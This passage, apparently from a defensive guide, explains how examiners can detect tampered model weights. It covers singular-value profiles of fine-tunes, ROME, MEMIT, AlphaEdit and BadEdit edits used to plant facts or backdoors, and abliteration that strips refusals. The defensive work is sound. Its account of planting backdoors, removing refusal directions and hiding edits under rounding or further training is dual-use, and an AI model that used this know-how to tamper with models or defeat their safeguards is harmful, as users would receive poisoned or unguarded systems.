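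A legitimate adapter can have rank one. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues cite a report in which Schulman and the company Thinking Machines Lab found that rank-one LoRA can match full training in reinforcement learning. A stable rank near 1 is therefore unremarkable if the model's page declares a rank-one adapter and the same types of matrices have this low stable rank throughout the model.

### Effects on the base's singular values and directions

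Besides computing the singular values of ΔW, an examiner can compare those of the base matrix W with those of the suspect's version W′. Corresponding singular values can differ by at most the largest singular value of ΔW. A singular vector with a large singular value also rotates only slightly if ΔW is small compared with the gap between that singular value and the next.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning leaves a layer's singular values almost unchanged and barely rotates its strongest directions, while supervised fine-tuning visibly changes both. They also saw this contrast between two Qwen3 14B models with similar accuracy in mathematics.

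Zhu, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *ISO*, measured the distance between the two lists of singular values as the square root of the sum of squared differences. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model after more than 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning, this distance was about 0.01% of the base's Frobenius norm and 3% of the norm of ΔW, which implies a relative delta norm of about 0.3%.

That run started from a supervised fine-tune of a mathematics model. For the supervised stage, the distance was 100 to 1,000 times larger relative to the base, and about 32% of the norm of ΔW. This implies a relative delta norm between 3% and 30%. The estimates are rough because they combine averages over many matrices. The training was also extensive enough to turn the model into a reasoning model, so a light supervised fine-tune should change the weights less.

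The earlier paper argued that the singular values stay stable because the structure of the base model steers reinforcement learning away from the model's strongest directions. *ISO* weakens that argument. Zhu, Cong and colleagues calculated how much a random change of the same size would disturb the singular values. Measured as a squared distance, reinforcement learning disturbed them 1.02 to 1.35 times as much as the random change would, depending on the matrix type, and the supervised stage disturbed them 89 to 1,364 times as much.

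A small disturbance to the singular values needs no special cause, because a random change would also produce one. An n by n matrix can change in n² independent directions, and to a first approximation only n of them affect its singular values. A random change therefore has about 1/√n of its norm in those n directions, which is 2.6% for n = 1,536 and close to the 3% in the experiment. A much higher percentage means that the change lies along the base's existing directions, as is common in supervised fine-tuning.

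Reinforcement learning does move the directions. In a 3-billion-parameter model that had gone through two stages of it, Zhu, Cong and colleagues tried to reproduce the change by recombining the base's strongest 90% of directions, without adding new ones. In the median matrix, this left 87% of the change unexplained. When they instead kept the base's singular values and let the directions on both sides move, only 1.8% remained unexplained. This is consistent with the earlier result about the strongest directions, because weaker ones often have nearly equal singular values, so even a small change can rotate them a long way.

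In another experiment, researchers took a model trained with reinforcement learning and restored the base model's singular values, but kept the new singular vectors. The model retained most of what it had learned. An examiner who compared only singular values could therefore miss a large change in behaviour.

### Reading a profile

These results give rough expectations for the three common kinds of fine-tune:

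| Declared training | Weights with the same bits | Where the changes are | Rank of ΔW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, on answers from elsewhere | About 1 to 19% | Every matrix | No built-in limit |
| Reinforcement learning | About 36 to 92% | Every matrix, but hardly any in the rescaling vectors | Nearly full |
| Merged LoRA | All of them, in matrices without an adapter | The chosen matrices, usually of the same types in every layer | At most the adapter's rank, apart from rounding and variants such as PiSSA |

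The first range comes from only three checkpoints and the second from 12, so a model outside them isn't necessarily suspicious. The examiner gets a better baseline by profiling several known fine-tunes of the same base, preferably with the same method and a similar amount of training.

Honest reinforcement learning can leave 90% of a model's weights unchanged, so sparse changes alone are not a sign of tampering. Their distribution across the matrices is more telling. If 80% of the weights are unchanged in every matrix, the pattern looks like reinforcement learning. If most matrices match the base exactly and one has changed almost throughout, it looks more like the result of an editing method such as ROME. The uploader may have had a legitimate reason to freeze the rest of the model, but should be able to name the setting that froze it.

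A matrix also deserves a closer look if its stable rank is far below that of its neighbours, as in layer 5 of the example, or if its relative delta norm is several times theirs. For a declared LoRA, the examiner should ask about any changed matrix that the adapter settings don't list, and about a seventeenth strong singular value when the declared rank is 16. Declared changes, such as removing refusals, can produce some of the same signs.

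Other mismatches often have a simple explanation. If a page lists reinforcement learning but 95% of the weights have changed, the page may name an earlier model than the real starting point, as in the Llama 3.1 example. Eurus-2 went through supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, so subtracting the original Qwen model would give a dense delta, while subtracting the supervised checkpoint gives the 77% in the table. If a supervised fine-tune left most weights unchanged, the trainer may have used a low learning rate or trained on the model's own filtered answers. The examiner can ask for the training settings and a sample of the data.

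## Recognizing locate-then-edit changes by rank and location

In the invented profile above, one down-projection had a stable rank of 1.3 while its neighbours had stable ranks above 200. Locate-then-edit methods produce this kind of pattern. They pick the layers where a model seems to recall facts and make a small update to one or a few matrices there. ROME, the method behind PoisonGPT, is the simplest of them, and MEMIT, AlphaEdit and BadEdit build on it. Each method calculates its update with a formula, so an examiner can predict how many matrices it changes and what rank the weight delta, ΔW, should have.

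### Why a ROME edit has rank one

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, recalls facts. They added noise to the subject of prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Then they restored one internal state at a time to its value from a run without noise. Restoring the layer 15 state at the subject's last token brought back 8.7 points. Restoring only the MLP contributions at that token brought back at most 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

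They therefore treat an MLP's down-projection W as a lookup table. Its input is a key k that represents the subject, and its output is a value v that carries what the model knows about the subject. Put all the existing keys side by side as the columns of a matrix K, and the values as the columns of V. If W is the best least-squares fit to these pairs, it satisfies

W K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ

To insert a fact, ROME looks for a matrix W′ that still fits the old pairs as well as possible but turns a new key k\* into exactly the new value v\*. The standard way to solve a least-squares problem with such a constraint introduces an unknown column vector Λ:

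W′ K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ + Λ k\*ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing C for K Kᵀ, gives

ΔW = Λ (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

A ROME edit adds a column vector times a row vector to a weight matrix, so the change has rank one. Each further ROME edit to the same matrix can raise the rank of the total change by one.

The matrix C describes how strongly ordinary text uses each input direction, and Meng and colleagues estimate it from a sample of Wikipedia. A small example shows what it does:

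```
W =  1  0     C =  4  0     k* =  1     v* =  1     ΔW =  0    0
     0  1          0  1           1           3           0.4  1.6
```

The old output for k\* is (1, 1), so the edit has to add 2 to the second number, which it does because 0.4 + 1.6 = 2. For an input of (1, 0), the most common direction in text, the edit shifts the output by only 0.4. A bottom row of 1 and 1 would insert the same fact with a smaller change (a norm of 1.41 instead of 1.65), but it would shift the output for (1, 0) by 1. ROME's edit is larger because it is chosen to reduce side effects, and the larger size helps an examiner who is looking for large edits.

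The program gets k\* by averaging the MLP's hidden values at the subject's last token over 50 short random prefixes. It gets v\* by searching for an output vector that makes the model give the new answer, with a penalty for changing how the model continues "[subject] is a". It changes the weights only once, after computing both vectors, in a single down-projection.

The edited layer is usually a preset. According to *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), the default in GPT-J is layer 6, chosen from averaged tracing results. *CounterMoral* (2026), which edits moral judgements, skipped the tracing and used the default layer in the EasyEdit toolkit. Meng and colleagues conjecture that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact. ROME's formula also works on matrices outside the MLP, because any linear map can serve as a lookup table. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*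 (2024) applied it to several linear maps in Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer. A rank-one change in a middle down-projection therefore fits ROME's usual settings, but the examiner should compute ΔW for every matrix.

### MEMIT, AlphaEdit and BadEdit

MEMIT inserts many facts at once. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, no longer require an exact match for each new key. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, ROME treats the new fact as a constraint, while MEMIT adds its error to the errors on the old pairs and minimizes the total. The update is

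ΔW = R K₁ᵀ (C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Each new fact has one column in K₁, which contains its key, and one in R, which contains the difference between the wanted value and the current one. The product R K₁ᵀ therefore has rank at most the number of facts, and multiplying by the inverse doesn't raise it. Facts about the same subject share a key, so ten new facts about one person still give an update of rank one. For a single fact with the same key and the same required shift, the MEMIT update points in the same direction as ROME's but is smaller.

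MEMIT also spreads each fact over several layers, which in GPT-J are layers 3 to 8. It calculates how the residual stream should change at the last of these layers, then edits them from the lowest up so that each contributes a roughly equal share. A single fact therefore leaves a rank-one delta in each of six adjacent down-projections, with each delta accounting for about a sixth of the change. A GPT-J down-projection has a rank of at most 4,096, so when Meng and colleagues inserted 10,000 facts, the number of facts no longer limited the rank of the deltas.

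AlphaEdit adds a projection to this formula. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and find the input directions that these keys hardly use. A matrix P removes everything else from the update:

ΔW = R K₁ᵀ P (KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits, which the method is also designed to preserve, and I is the identity matrix. The update still begins with R K₁ᵀ, so the number of facts still limits its rank. The ranks of successive batches can add up. Fang and colleagues inserted 2,000 facts into Llama 3 8B, so the change to each edited matrix could have a rank as high as 2,000 out of a possible 4,096.

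In the same experiment, 2,000 successive ROME edits damaged the model so badly that it gave the wanted answer only 2% of the time on ZsRE, a set of factual questions, down from 37% before editing. With AlphaEdit, it reached 94%. Someone planting hundreds of facts therefore has little reason to use ROME, so the clean rank-one case is most likely when there are only a few edits.

*BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) installs backdoors with a MEMIT-style update to three adjacent down-projections, in layers 15 to 17 of GPT-2 XL or 5 to 7 of GPT-J. ΔW is the sum of two terms, one computed from 15 examples with the trigger and the other from the same examples without it. Each term has a rank of at most 15, so ΔW has a rank of at most 30. The method splits the examples into batches, but this doesn't raise the limit. The layers can vary here too, since the attack worked nearly every time between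 layers 15 and 35 of GPT-2 XL.

| Method | Matrices changed | Rank of ΔW in each |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | One down-projection | 1 per edit |
| MEMIT | Adjacent down-projections, for example six in GPT-J | At most the number of facts |
| AlphaEdit | Five adjacent down-projections in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3, six in GPT-J | At most the number of facts |
| BadEdit | Three adjacent down-projections | At most 30, with 15 examples |

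The layer range depends on the settings as well as the method. Fang and colleagues edit layers 4 to 8 of Llama 3, while *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) runs MEMIT on layers 5 to 10 of a LLaMA model. Matrix names also vary between papers. W_fc means the down-projection in *BadEdit* but the matrix before it in the ROME paper, so an examiner should identify matrices by their function and shape.

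If only three to six neighbouring down-projections differ from the base, and each difference has just a few strong singular values, the pattern matches the one in the table for an edit and would be unusual for a merged LoRA. In an edit, the number of strong values should also be similar across the changed layers, because each layer stores the same facts.

### The SVD of an edit saved in bfloat16

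Suppose somebody applies one ROME edit, with an illustrative norm of 5, to a down-projection of 4,096 by 14,336 weights and saves the result in bfloat16. A typical weight changes by about 0.00065, which is several bfloat16 steps for a weight near 0.02. Rounding adds an error with a standard deviation of about 0.000035 per weight, assuming errors are spread evenly over half a step in either direction.

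The examiner subtracts the base and takes the SVD of ΔW. The first singular value is 5. The other 4,095 come from rounding, and the largest of them is about

0.000035 × (√4,096 + √14,336) = 0.0064

None of the singular values is zero, so the exact rank is 4,096, the highest possible. The rank a program reports depends on the cutoff below which it treats a value as zero. In NumPy, Python's standard numerical library, that cutoff depends on the number format. For this ΔW, NumPy would report a rank of 4,096 in 64-bit arithmetic and 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, where the cutoff is 0.0085. If the edit had a norm of 3, the 32-bit cutoff would drop to 0.0051, below many of the rounding values, and the reported rank would rise to several hundred.

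The stable rank has no cutoff. The squared norm of the edit is 25, and the squared norm of all the rounding errors together is about 0.072:

stable rank = (25 + 0.072) / 25 = 1.003

An examiner should therefore use the stable rank, or plot the singular values and look for the gap. The plot is more useful for a MEMIT edit with 20 facts because it can show up to 20 singular values above the rounding level. The stable rank is lower than 20 whenever some of those values are much larger than others.

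Rounding can erase much of a weaker edit, so its maker would have to check that the planted answer still works after saving.

### An edit on top of ordinary training

A tamperer can also fine-tune the model before or after editing it, so that ΔW contains both changes. Assume at first that training changed every weight independently, with a standard deviation of s. A result from random matrix theory gives the size at which a rank-one edit begins to show in the singular values of such a matrix:

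norm of the edit > s × (rows × columns)^¼

For the 4,096 by 14,336 matrix, the fourth root is about 87.5. With s = 0.0001, a light fine-tune, the threshold is about 0.009. The training changes have a total norm of about 0.77, so an edit could in principle show up even if its norm is little more than 1% of that. This is possible because the training changes are spread over 4,096 directions and the edit is concentrated in one.

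| Norm of the edit | Largest singular value of ΔW | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.0184 | 1,740 |
| 0.01 | 0.0185 | 1,710 |
| 0.02 | 0.0245 | 980 |
| 0.05 | 0.0518 | 220 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 1.02 |

Just above the threshold, the edit raises the largest singular value by less than 1%, which is too little to notice. At a norm of 0.05, the largest value is nearly three times the second, but the stable rank is still 220. Comparing the first two singular values with each other and with those in neighbouring layers is therefore a better test than looking for a stable rank near 1.

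This threshold is too low for real fine-tunes, whose changes aren't independent. For each training example, the gradient for a matrix is a sum of products of a column vector and a row vector, and each product has the same form as a ROME edit. The row vectors are the inputs to the matrix. Inputs from ordinary text have a lot in common, so over many steps the changes add up in certain directions and raise the largest singular values. The bands of changed weights that Zhu, Zhang and colleagues found after reinforcement learning would raise them too.

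In the invented profile, for example, only ordinary training had changed layer 4, and the largest singular value of that change was 0.032. The changes there have a standard deviation of about 0.00006, for which the formula gives a threshold of 0.005, so training's strongest direction is about six times the threshold. An edit with a norm of 0.02 would add one more direction to dozens of similar strength, and the singular values would not distinguish it from the others.

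A declared LoRA leaves less room for this, because its rank gives an expected count of strong singular values. Full fine-tuning has no such count, so the practical threshold is the largest singular value seen in the same matrix across known honest fine-tunes of the same base.

The person making the edit can't make it arbitrarily small either. Since ΔW has to map k\* to v\* − Wk\*, its norm must be at least the length of v\* − Wk\* divided by the length of k\*. If the output has to move by 4 and the key has length 10, an edit to a single matrix needs a norm of at least 0.4. The required shift is often large compared with the original hidden state. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* caps it at 75% of that state's length in GPT-J and 90% in LLaMA. MEMIT divides the shift among several layers, so each delta is smaller, but the examiner has several matrices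 in which to find the edit.

### Recovering the edited subject from ΔW

The SVD also contains information about what the edit does. In a rank-one ROME edit, the right singular vector v points along C⁻¹k\*, where k\* is the key of the edited subject. The examiner can estimate C by running ordinary text through the base, then compute C v, which points along k\*. In the two-by-two example, v is proportional to (0.25, 1), and multiplying (0.25, 1) by C gives (1, 1), which is k\*.

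The examiner can then use the base model to compute keys for a long list of names of people, places and companies, and look for the name whose key is most similar to C v. For PoisonGPT, the list would have had to include a phrase like "first man who landed on the moon". This search is much easier than trying prompts on the suspect model, because the examiner only has to guess the subject, not the question, and can rank the whole list with one comparison per entry.

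When an edit changes several facts, each singular vector is a blend of keys, so the examiner can instead check whether a candidate's C⁻¹k lies in the span of the strong right singular vectors. AlphaEdit's projection removes part of every key, so the examiner would have to apply the same projection to the candidates. These checks follow from the formulas, but nobody seems to have measured how well they work on a file that was later rounded or trained further.

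Identifying the subject of an edit is useful because honest and malicious edits leave the same footprint. People developed these methods to correct outdated facts, such as who is the chancellor of Germany, and an uploader who made one such correction leaves the same kind of rank-one delta as a propagandist. Once the examiner has a likely subject, they can ask both models about it and compare the answers.

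### Examining an edited matrix without the base

Without the base model, the examiner can't compute ΔW and has to look for traces in the edited matrix itself. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried several ways of doing this in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*. They made thousands of single-fact edits in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, mostly with ROME and a variant, r-ROME. The edits came from CounterFact, a set of false statements sorted by relation, such as a person's mother tongue or a company's headquarters.

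#### Row similarity

In a rank-one update, all rows are multiples of the same vector. If most of the multiples have the same sign, adding the update pulls the rows of the matrix in one direction and makes them more alike. Youssef and colleagues measured this as the average cosine similarity over all pairs of rows. (They write the down-projection with one row per hidden unit, so their rows are the columns of the matrix in the example above.)

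In GPT-2 XL, the average was 0.00009 before editing and between 0.0055 and 0.018 afterwards, depending on the relation. In GPT-J, it rose from 0.0002 to between 0.0016 and 0.0053. The edited matrices also differed clearly from the unedited matrices in the other layers, so an examiner could identify the edited layer without a reference model.

In Llama 3, the row similarity was almost exactly zero both before and after the edit. Over 80% of the update's rows pointed the same way in the GPT models, but only about half did in Llama 3, so their effects cancelled out. This may be because Llama uses a gated MLP, whose hidden values are positive about as often as negative. A normal row similarity is therefore no evidence that a Llama-type model is unedited.

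#### The count of changed predictions

The second test uses the singular values of the edited matrix W′. Youssef and colleagues suspected that a ROME edit is strong enough to appear among the top rank-one pieces of W′, so they compared the direction of the update's rows with that of each piece. In GPT-2 XL, the top piece closely matched the update's direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. In GPT-J, the similarity was 0.77 for the first piece and 0.45 for the second. In Llama 3, the edit was spread over several pieces, and none had an average similarity above 0.37.

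These figures also give a rough idea of how large real ROME edits are. A 4,096 by 14,336 matrix of random weights with a standard deviation of 0.02 has a largest singular value of about 3.7, and a trained matrix can have larger ones. An edit that shows up among the top pieces must have a norm of roughly that size. That is hundreds of times the idealized threshold of 0.009, so an examiner with the base model should see the edit easily, even on top of a moderate fine-tune.

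To turn this into a test, Youssef and colleagues removed the top piece of the matrix, then the top two, and so on up to 15. Each time, they had the model continue the same 100 Wikipedia passages by five tokens, and they counted the different continuations of each passage. Removing pieces from an ordinary matrix should change the continuations less, because no single fact dominates its top pieces. For GPT-J, passages averaged 1.37 different continuations with the original matrix and 2.46 with an edited one. For Llama 3, the averages were 1.36 and 1.84.

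The test needs no knowledge of the edit, and it works on Llama 3, where row similarity fails. But an examiner has one suspect matrix and no unedited version of it, so a count of 1.8 is hard to interpret. Comparing it with the counts for neighbouring layers would help, although Youssef and colleagues don't report how much these vary between layers.

They also compared edited matrices only with the original ones, not with matrices from ordinary fine-tunes. Zhu, Cong and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning can change a matrix along its strongest directions. Such changes might also raise the count, so the false alarm rate on ordinary fine-tunes is unknown for both tests.

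#### Recovery of the planted answer

Youssef and colleagues also trained the model to output the answer planted in an edited matrix, a method they call EditScope. They made 600 edited versions of the same matrix and inserted them into the model one by one. The prompt was always the same five meaningless new tokens, so only the matrix changed. They tuned the other weights of a single layer until the model responded to each matrix with its planted answer, for example "Glasgow".

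| Model and method | Correct answer, relations seen in training | Correct answer, other relations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| GPT-J, ROME | 97.6% | 94.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, ROME | 96.5% | 91.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ROME | 91.2% | 87.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MEMIT | 91.2% | 83.4% |
| Mistral 7B, MEMIT | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 1.9% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit | 2.8% | 0.1% |

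Youssef and colleagues attribute the high scores to overfitting by the editing method, which makes the planted answer far more probable than it needs to be. They think AlphaEdit avoids this overfitting, so the answer is much less prominent in the weights.

A simpler program predicted the relation by compressing each edited matrix to 50 numbers and feeding them to a linear classifier. It chose correctly among 30 relations 65% of the time for GPT-2 XL, 57% for GPT-J and 27% for Llama 3, compared with under 4% for random guessing. An examiner who had both the answer, such as "Glasgow", and the relation, such as "headquarters", would have a short list of prompts to try.

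These results are hard to use in the situation Youssef and colleagues designed them for. The researchers assume that the examiner doesn't have the original matrix, but they made their 600 training examples by editing it. An examiner without it would have to make the training edits on top of the suspect model's existing edit, which the researchers did not test. The examiner would also have to know the edited layer and guess the method. Both requirements are easy to meet with a copy of the base, but then the examiner also has ΔW.

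#### Reversal

Removing the components with the largest singular values can also undo an edit. Youssef and colleagues removed them from the edited matrix, or from all edited matrices at once for methods that change several, and checked whether the model's next token was the same as before the edit.

| Model and method | Pieces removed for the best result | Original answer restored |
|---|---|---|
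| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 11 | 94.5% |
| GPT-J, ROME | 14 | 80.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, ROME | 15 | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ROME | 13 | 62.9% |
| Mistral 7B, MEMIT | 54 | 74.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MEMIT | 33 | 54.9% |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 475 | 81% |
| Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit | 2,162 | 64% |

Removing a single piece restored the original answer for 87% of the ROME edits in GPT-2 XL but only 5% in Llama 3, which is consistent with the edit being spread over several pieces in Llama 3. For AlphaEdit in Llama 3, the best result required removing more than half of the 4,096 pieces. Bulk edits were about as reversible as single edits, or somewhat less so. After MEMIT inserted 1,000 facts into each model, removing pieces restored at most 67% of the original answers in Mistral, 59% in GPT-J and 47% in Qwen.

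The planted answer usually disappeared even when the original answer didn't return. At the settings in the table, it survived in 1% of the ROME edits in GPT-2 XL and 6% in Llama 3, but in 26% in Qwen. One Qwen edit had made Nissan the maker of the BMW 5 Series, and the model still named Nissan after the reversal. GPT-2 XL had originally located one highway in Georgia. An edit changed its answer to Venezuela, and after the reversal it answered Mexico.

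Youssef and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between the original and repaired models, or how much their next-token probabilities differ. On the edited prompts, it fell from 11.6 to 0.2 in GPT-J and from 9.0 to 1.5 in Qwen. Repaired Llama 3 models did about as well as edited ones on six standard language tests, which suggests that removing 15 pieces does little general damage.

They chose the number of pieces by checking against the original answers, which an examiner without the base doesn't have. The procedure can still help investigate a specific suspicion. If a model gives a strange answer about a company's headquarters, the examiner can remove the top pieces from one down-projection at a time and repeat the question. If the answer changes only when the examiner alters layer 5, and unrelated answers stay the same, that suggests an edit in that layer. With AlphaEdit, an unchanged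 answer is only weak evidence that there was no edit. An examiner who can still find a copy of the base should therefore get it. A single AlphaEdit fact is still a rank-one change in each edited matrix, so subtracting the base weights reveals it as directly as it does a MEMIT edit.

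## Refusal removal and other openly made changes that resemble hidden edits

A checkpoint can contain rank-one changes in dozens of matrices and still be exactly what its page describes. This is true of many models published as "abliterated" or "uncensored", whose makers edited the weights so that the model stops refusing requests. Hurtado (2026) writes in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* that such models appear within days of a major release, and counts over 1,000 made with one tool, Heretic. An examiner who treated every low-rank delta as a hidden edit would wrongly accuse many of these makers.

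### One direction removed from many matrices

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports that refusal in 13 open chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters, depends mainly on one direction in the residual stream. Erasing that direction while a model was running largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests. Adding the direction made the model refuse harmless requests too, such as one for the health benefits of yoga.

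The weight edit makes this erasure permanent. It changes the matrices that write to the residual stream so that they no longer write along that direction. Let r be the direction, as a column vector of length 1. The formula in Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, includes a strength α, which is 1 for complete removal:

ΔW = −α r rᵀW

Here are two matrices from different layers, with α = 1:

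```
r =  0.6     layer 1   W =  1  2     rᵀW =  3  2     ΔW =  -1.8  -1.2
     0.8                    3  1                           -2.4  -1.6

             layer 2   W =  2  0     rᵀW =  2  4     ΔW =  -1.2  -2.4
                            1  5                           -1.6  -3.2
```

Every column of both deltas is a multiple of (0.6, 0.8), so each delta has rank one and both have r as their left singular vector, up to sign. The right singular vectors differ because they come from each layer's own weights.

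A ROME edit also has rank one, but it usually changes only one down-projection matrix, and its two vectors encode one fact. Arditi and colleagues' edit changes the attention-output and down-projection matrices in every layer, as well as the embedding.

A fact edit can also produce a shared left singular vector. MEMIT divides one required shift of the residual stream among several layers, so its deltas for a single fact point in roughly the same output direction. To distinguish the two, the examiner computes uᵀW, where u is the left singular vector of ΔW and W is the base's weight matrix. After an ablation, the result is a multiple of ΔW's right singular vector. After a MEMIT edit, the right singular vector depends on the subject's key instead, and two unrelated vectors of 14,336 numbers typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.01. A match is weaker evidence of ablation if u is one of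 the base's own strongest output directions, because any change that strengthens or weakens that direction also passes. The test follows from the formulas, but nobody seems to have measured its error rate.

The edit is large enough to see easily. Completely removing one direction from a 4,096 by 14,336 down-projection of random weights with a standard deviation of 0.02 gives a ΔW with a norm of about 2.4, or 1.6% of the base's norm. Rounding to bfloat16 adds singular values of at most about 0.006, so ΔW's stable rank is about 1.01.

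Hurtado tested how well low rank alone identifies such models. For each attention-output and down-projection matrix in the middle third of the layers, Hurtado measured the share of ΔW's squared norm in its largest rank-one piece, which equals 1 divided by the stable rank, and then averaged the shares. A threshold of 0.5 caught 90% of 57 public uncensored models, but it also flagged 22% of 37 ordinary fine-tunes and merges. In one test, mistaking the pretrained version for the base of an edited instruction-tuned model lowered the value only from 1.0 to 0.77, still above the threshold.

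### Variants that blur the pattern

Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, edited ten models with several methods in Heretic. These methods change only the attention-output and down-projection matrices, and the strength varies by layer. Heretic can use one direction for all layers or a separate one for each. With separate directions, every delta still has rank one, but the left singular vectors no longer match across layers. The examiner can still compare uᵀW with the right singular vector, since this needs only one matrix at a time.

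Norm-preserving variants rescale each row of the edited matrix to its original length. The scaling factor differs slightly from row to row, so the exact edit has full rank. Heretic stores an approximation with a rank of at most 3. Removing one direction usually shortens each row very little, so the edit's first singular value should still be much larger than the others.

Another method removes four directions at once, and with the rescaling its deltas have a rank of up to 6. For these deltas, the examiner should compare the spaces spanned by the strong left singular vectors rather than individual vectors.

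Heretic's current default, arbitrary-rank ablation (ARA), fits a separate rank-50 update to each matrix instead of using a direction. The result looks like a merged rank-50 LoRA confined to two types of matrix. Looking for a shared direction or comparing with uᵀW therefore doesn't help to identify it.

Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 rescale each layer's output before adding it to the residual stream. Young also tried an edit that corrects for these scaling factors. The correction makes the left singular vectors differ between layers even when r is the same, so an examiner has to include the factors in the calculation to recover r.

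The shared direction can also be on the input side. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026), a political-bias study by a member of Taiwan's parliament, describes edits of the form ΔW = −α(Wr)rᵀ to the matrices that read from the residual stream. The shared direction r is then the right singular vector, so an examiner should compare both left and right singular vectors across layers. In mixture-of-experts models, one tensor may hold the down-projections of all experts in a layer, and the examiner has to separate them before computing ranks.

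### Other changes with a similar footprint

A steering vector is a fixed vector added to the residual stream to push the model towards some behaviour, as in the yoga example. Someone can store it as a bias, a vector that a layer adds to its output whatever the input. Many models have no biases there, so the file inventory may show an extra tensor. Someone can instead approximate the steering vector's effect by changing an output matrix, which gives a rank-one delta whose left singular vector is the steering vector.

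Retraining the embedding row of one token also gives a rank-one delta. If the file stores one row per token, the left singular vector has a single nonzero entry, and its position identifies the token. Changed rows are normal for new or reserved tokens, but a changed row for an existing rare word needs more explanation because the word could be a trigger.

Unlearning is training meant to make a model forget particular knowledge, such as the text of a copyrighted book. The resulting weight change has no fixed rank. Some methods train only the MLPs of a few neighbouring layers, which is also where MEMIT makes its edits.

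| Kind of change | Matrices touched | Rank of ΔW | Directions shared across layers? | What else to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation of one refusal direction | Attention-output and down-projection matrices in many layers, sometimes the embedding | 1 | Yes | Whether uᵀW matches the right singular vector |
| Norm-preserving ablation | The same two types | Full, or up to 3 in Heretic | Nearly, with one direction throughout | Whether the first singular value dominates |
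| Ablation with a direction per layer | The same two types | 1 | No | Each matrix separately |
| Ablation of several directions | The same two types | The number of directions, or up to 6 in Heretic | The space they span, if the editor used the same set | The number of strong singular values |
| ARA | The same two types, in a range of layers | Up to 50 | No | The declared tool and settings |
| Merged LoRA | Types the trainer chose, usually in every layer | At most the adapter's rank, with a few exceptions | Usually not | The separate adapter, if published |
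| Steering vector | A bias, or one output matrix | 1 if in a matrix | Usually only one layer changes | Extra tensors, and behaviour without the vector |
| Unlearning | Any, sometimes a few adjacent MLPs | No built-in limit | Usually not | The topic and the training data |
| Fact correction | One or a few adjacent down-projections | At most the number of facts | Roughly, for one fact in MEMIT | The list of corrected facts |
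| New token rows | Embedding and output matrix | At most the number of changed rows | Does not apply | Which tokens the rows belong to |

### Subtracting the declared change

If a declared change has a known form, the examiner can handle it like a declared merge. For the ablation of one refusal direction, there are four steps:

1. Check by hash that only the declared matrices differ.
2. Get r from the uploader, or estimate it from the first left singular vectors of the deltas.
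3. Fit the strength in each matrix: α = −(rᵀΔW · rᵀW) / (rᵀW · rᵀW).
4. Compute the residual, ΔW + α r rᵀW, and compare its singular values with those that rounding produces.

Suppose a model's page lists such an ablation in 64 matrices of a 32-layer model. After the subtraction, the largest singular value of the residual is about 0.006 in 63 of them but 0.9 in the down-projection of layer 5, so the declared change doesn't fully explain the difference in that matrix. The examiner can test the residual for an edited fact, and should estimate r again without layer 5 in case the extra change there distorted the first estimate.

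For a merged LoRA, the examiner calculates the product BA from the published adapter and subtracts it from ΔW. If the page gives only the rank, say 16, removing the 16 strongest pieces of ΔW is a poor substitute, because a hidden edit may be one of them. It is also hard to separate a hidden edit from the changes ARA makes. Heretic can publish the settings and checksums for a rebuild, but Young found that ARA models refitted on a different graphics card drifted further from the original results than those refitted on the same one. A rebuild that doesn't match exactly is therefore weak evidence of tampering.

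If the uploader also trained the model, the residual won't shrink to rounding error. The examiner then needs to compare the model with a harmless fine-tune made using the same recipe, like the one in *SilentCall* (2026), a paper on backdoors in AI agents.

Ko applied the first step to two published edits. In an edited version of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, 100 of 843 tensors differed from the original. In an edited Qwen model stored in two files, 144 of 1,223 tensors in the first file differed, and the second file was identical. All the changed tensors were of the types declared as edited, and the chat templates were unchanged. Ko adds that a fine-tune restricted to the same matrices would also pass this step, so the later steps are still needed.

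Those steps would be harder on these files because they store the weights in few bits. According to the page for the edited Bolt model, 4-bit rounding undid most of the edit in 28 matrices, leaving about half the intended direction in place even though the editor had set the strength to 2. An examiner would therefore estimate a strength far below the declared one, even if the editor had declared it honestly. In the Qwen model, 89 of the 144 changed tensors were in a more precise format than the originals. Their deltas also include the original file's rounding error, so the examiner should compare these tensors with the full-precision base.

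### Purpose and disclosure

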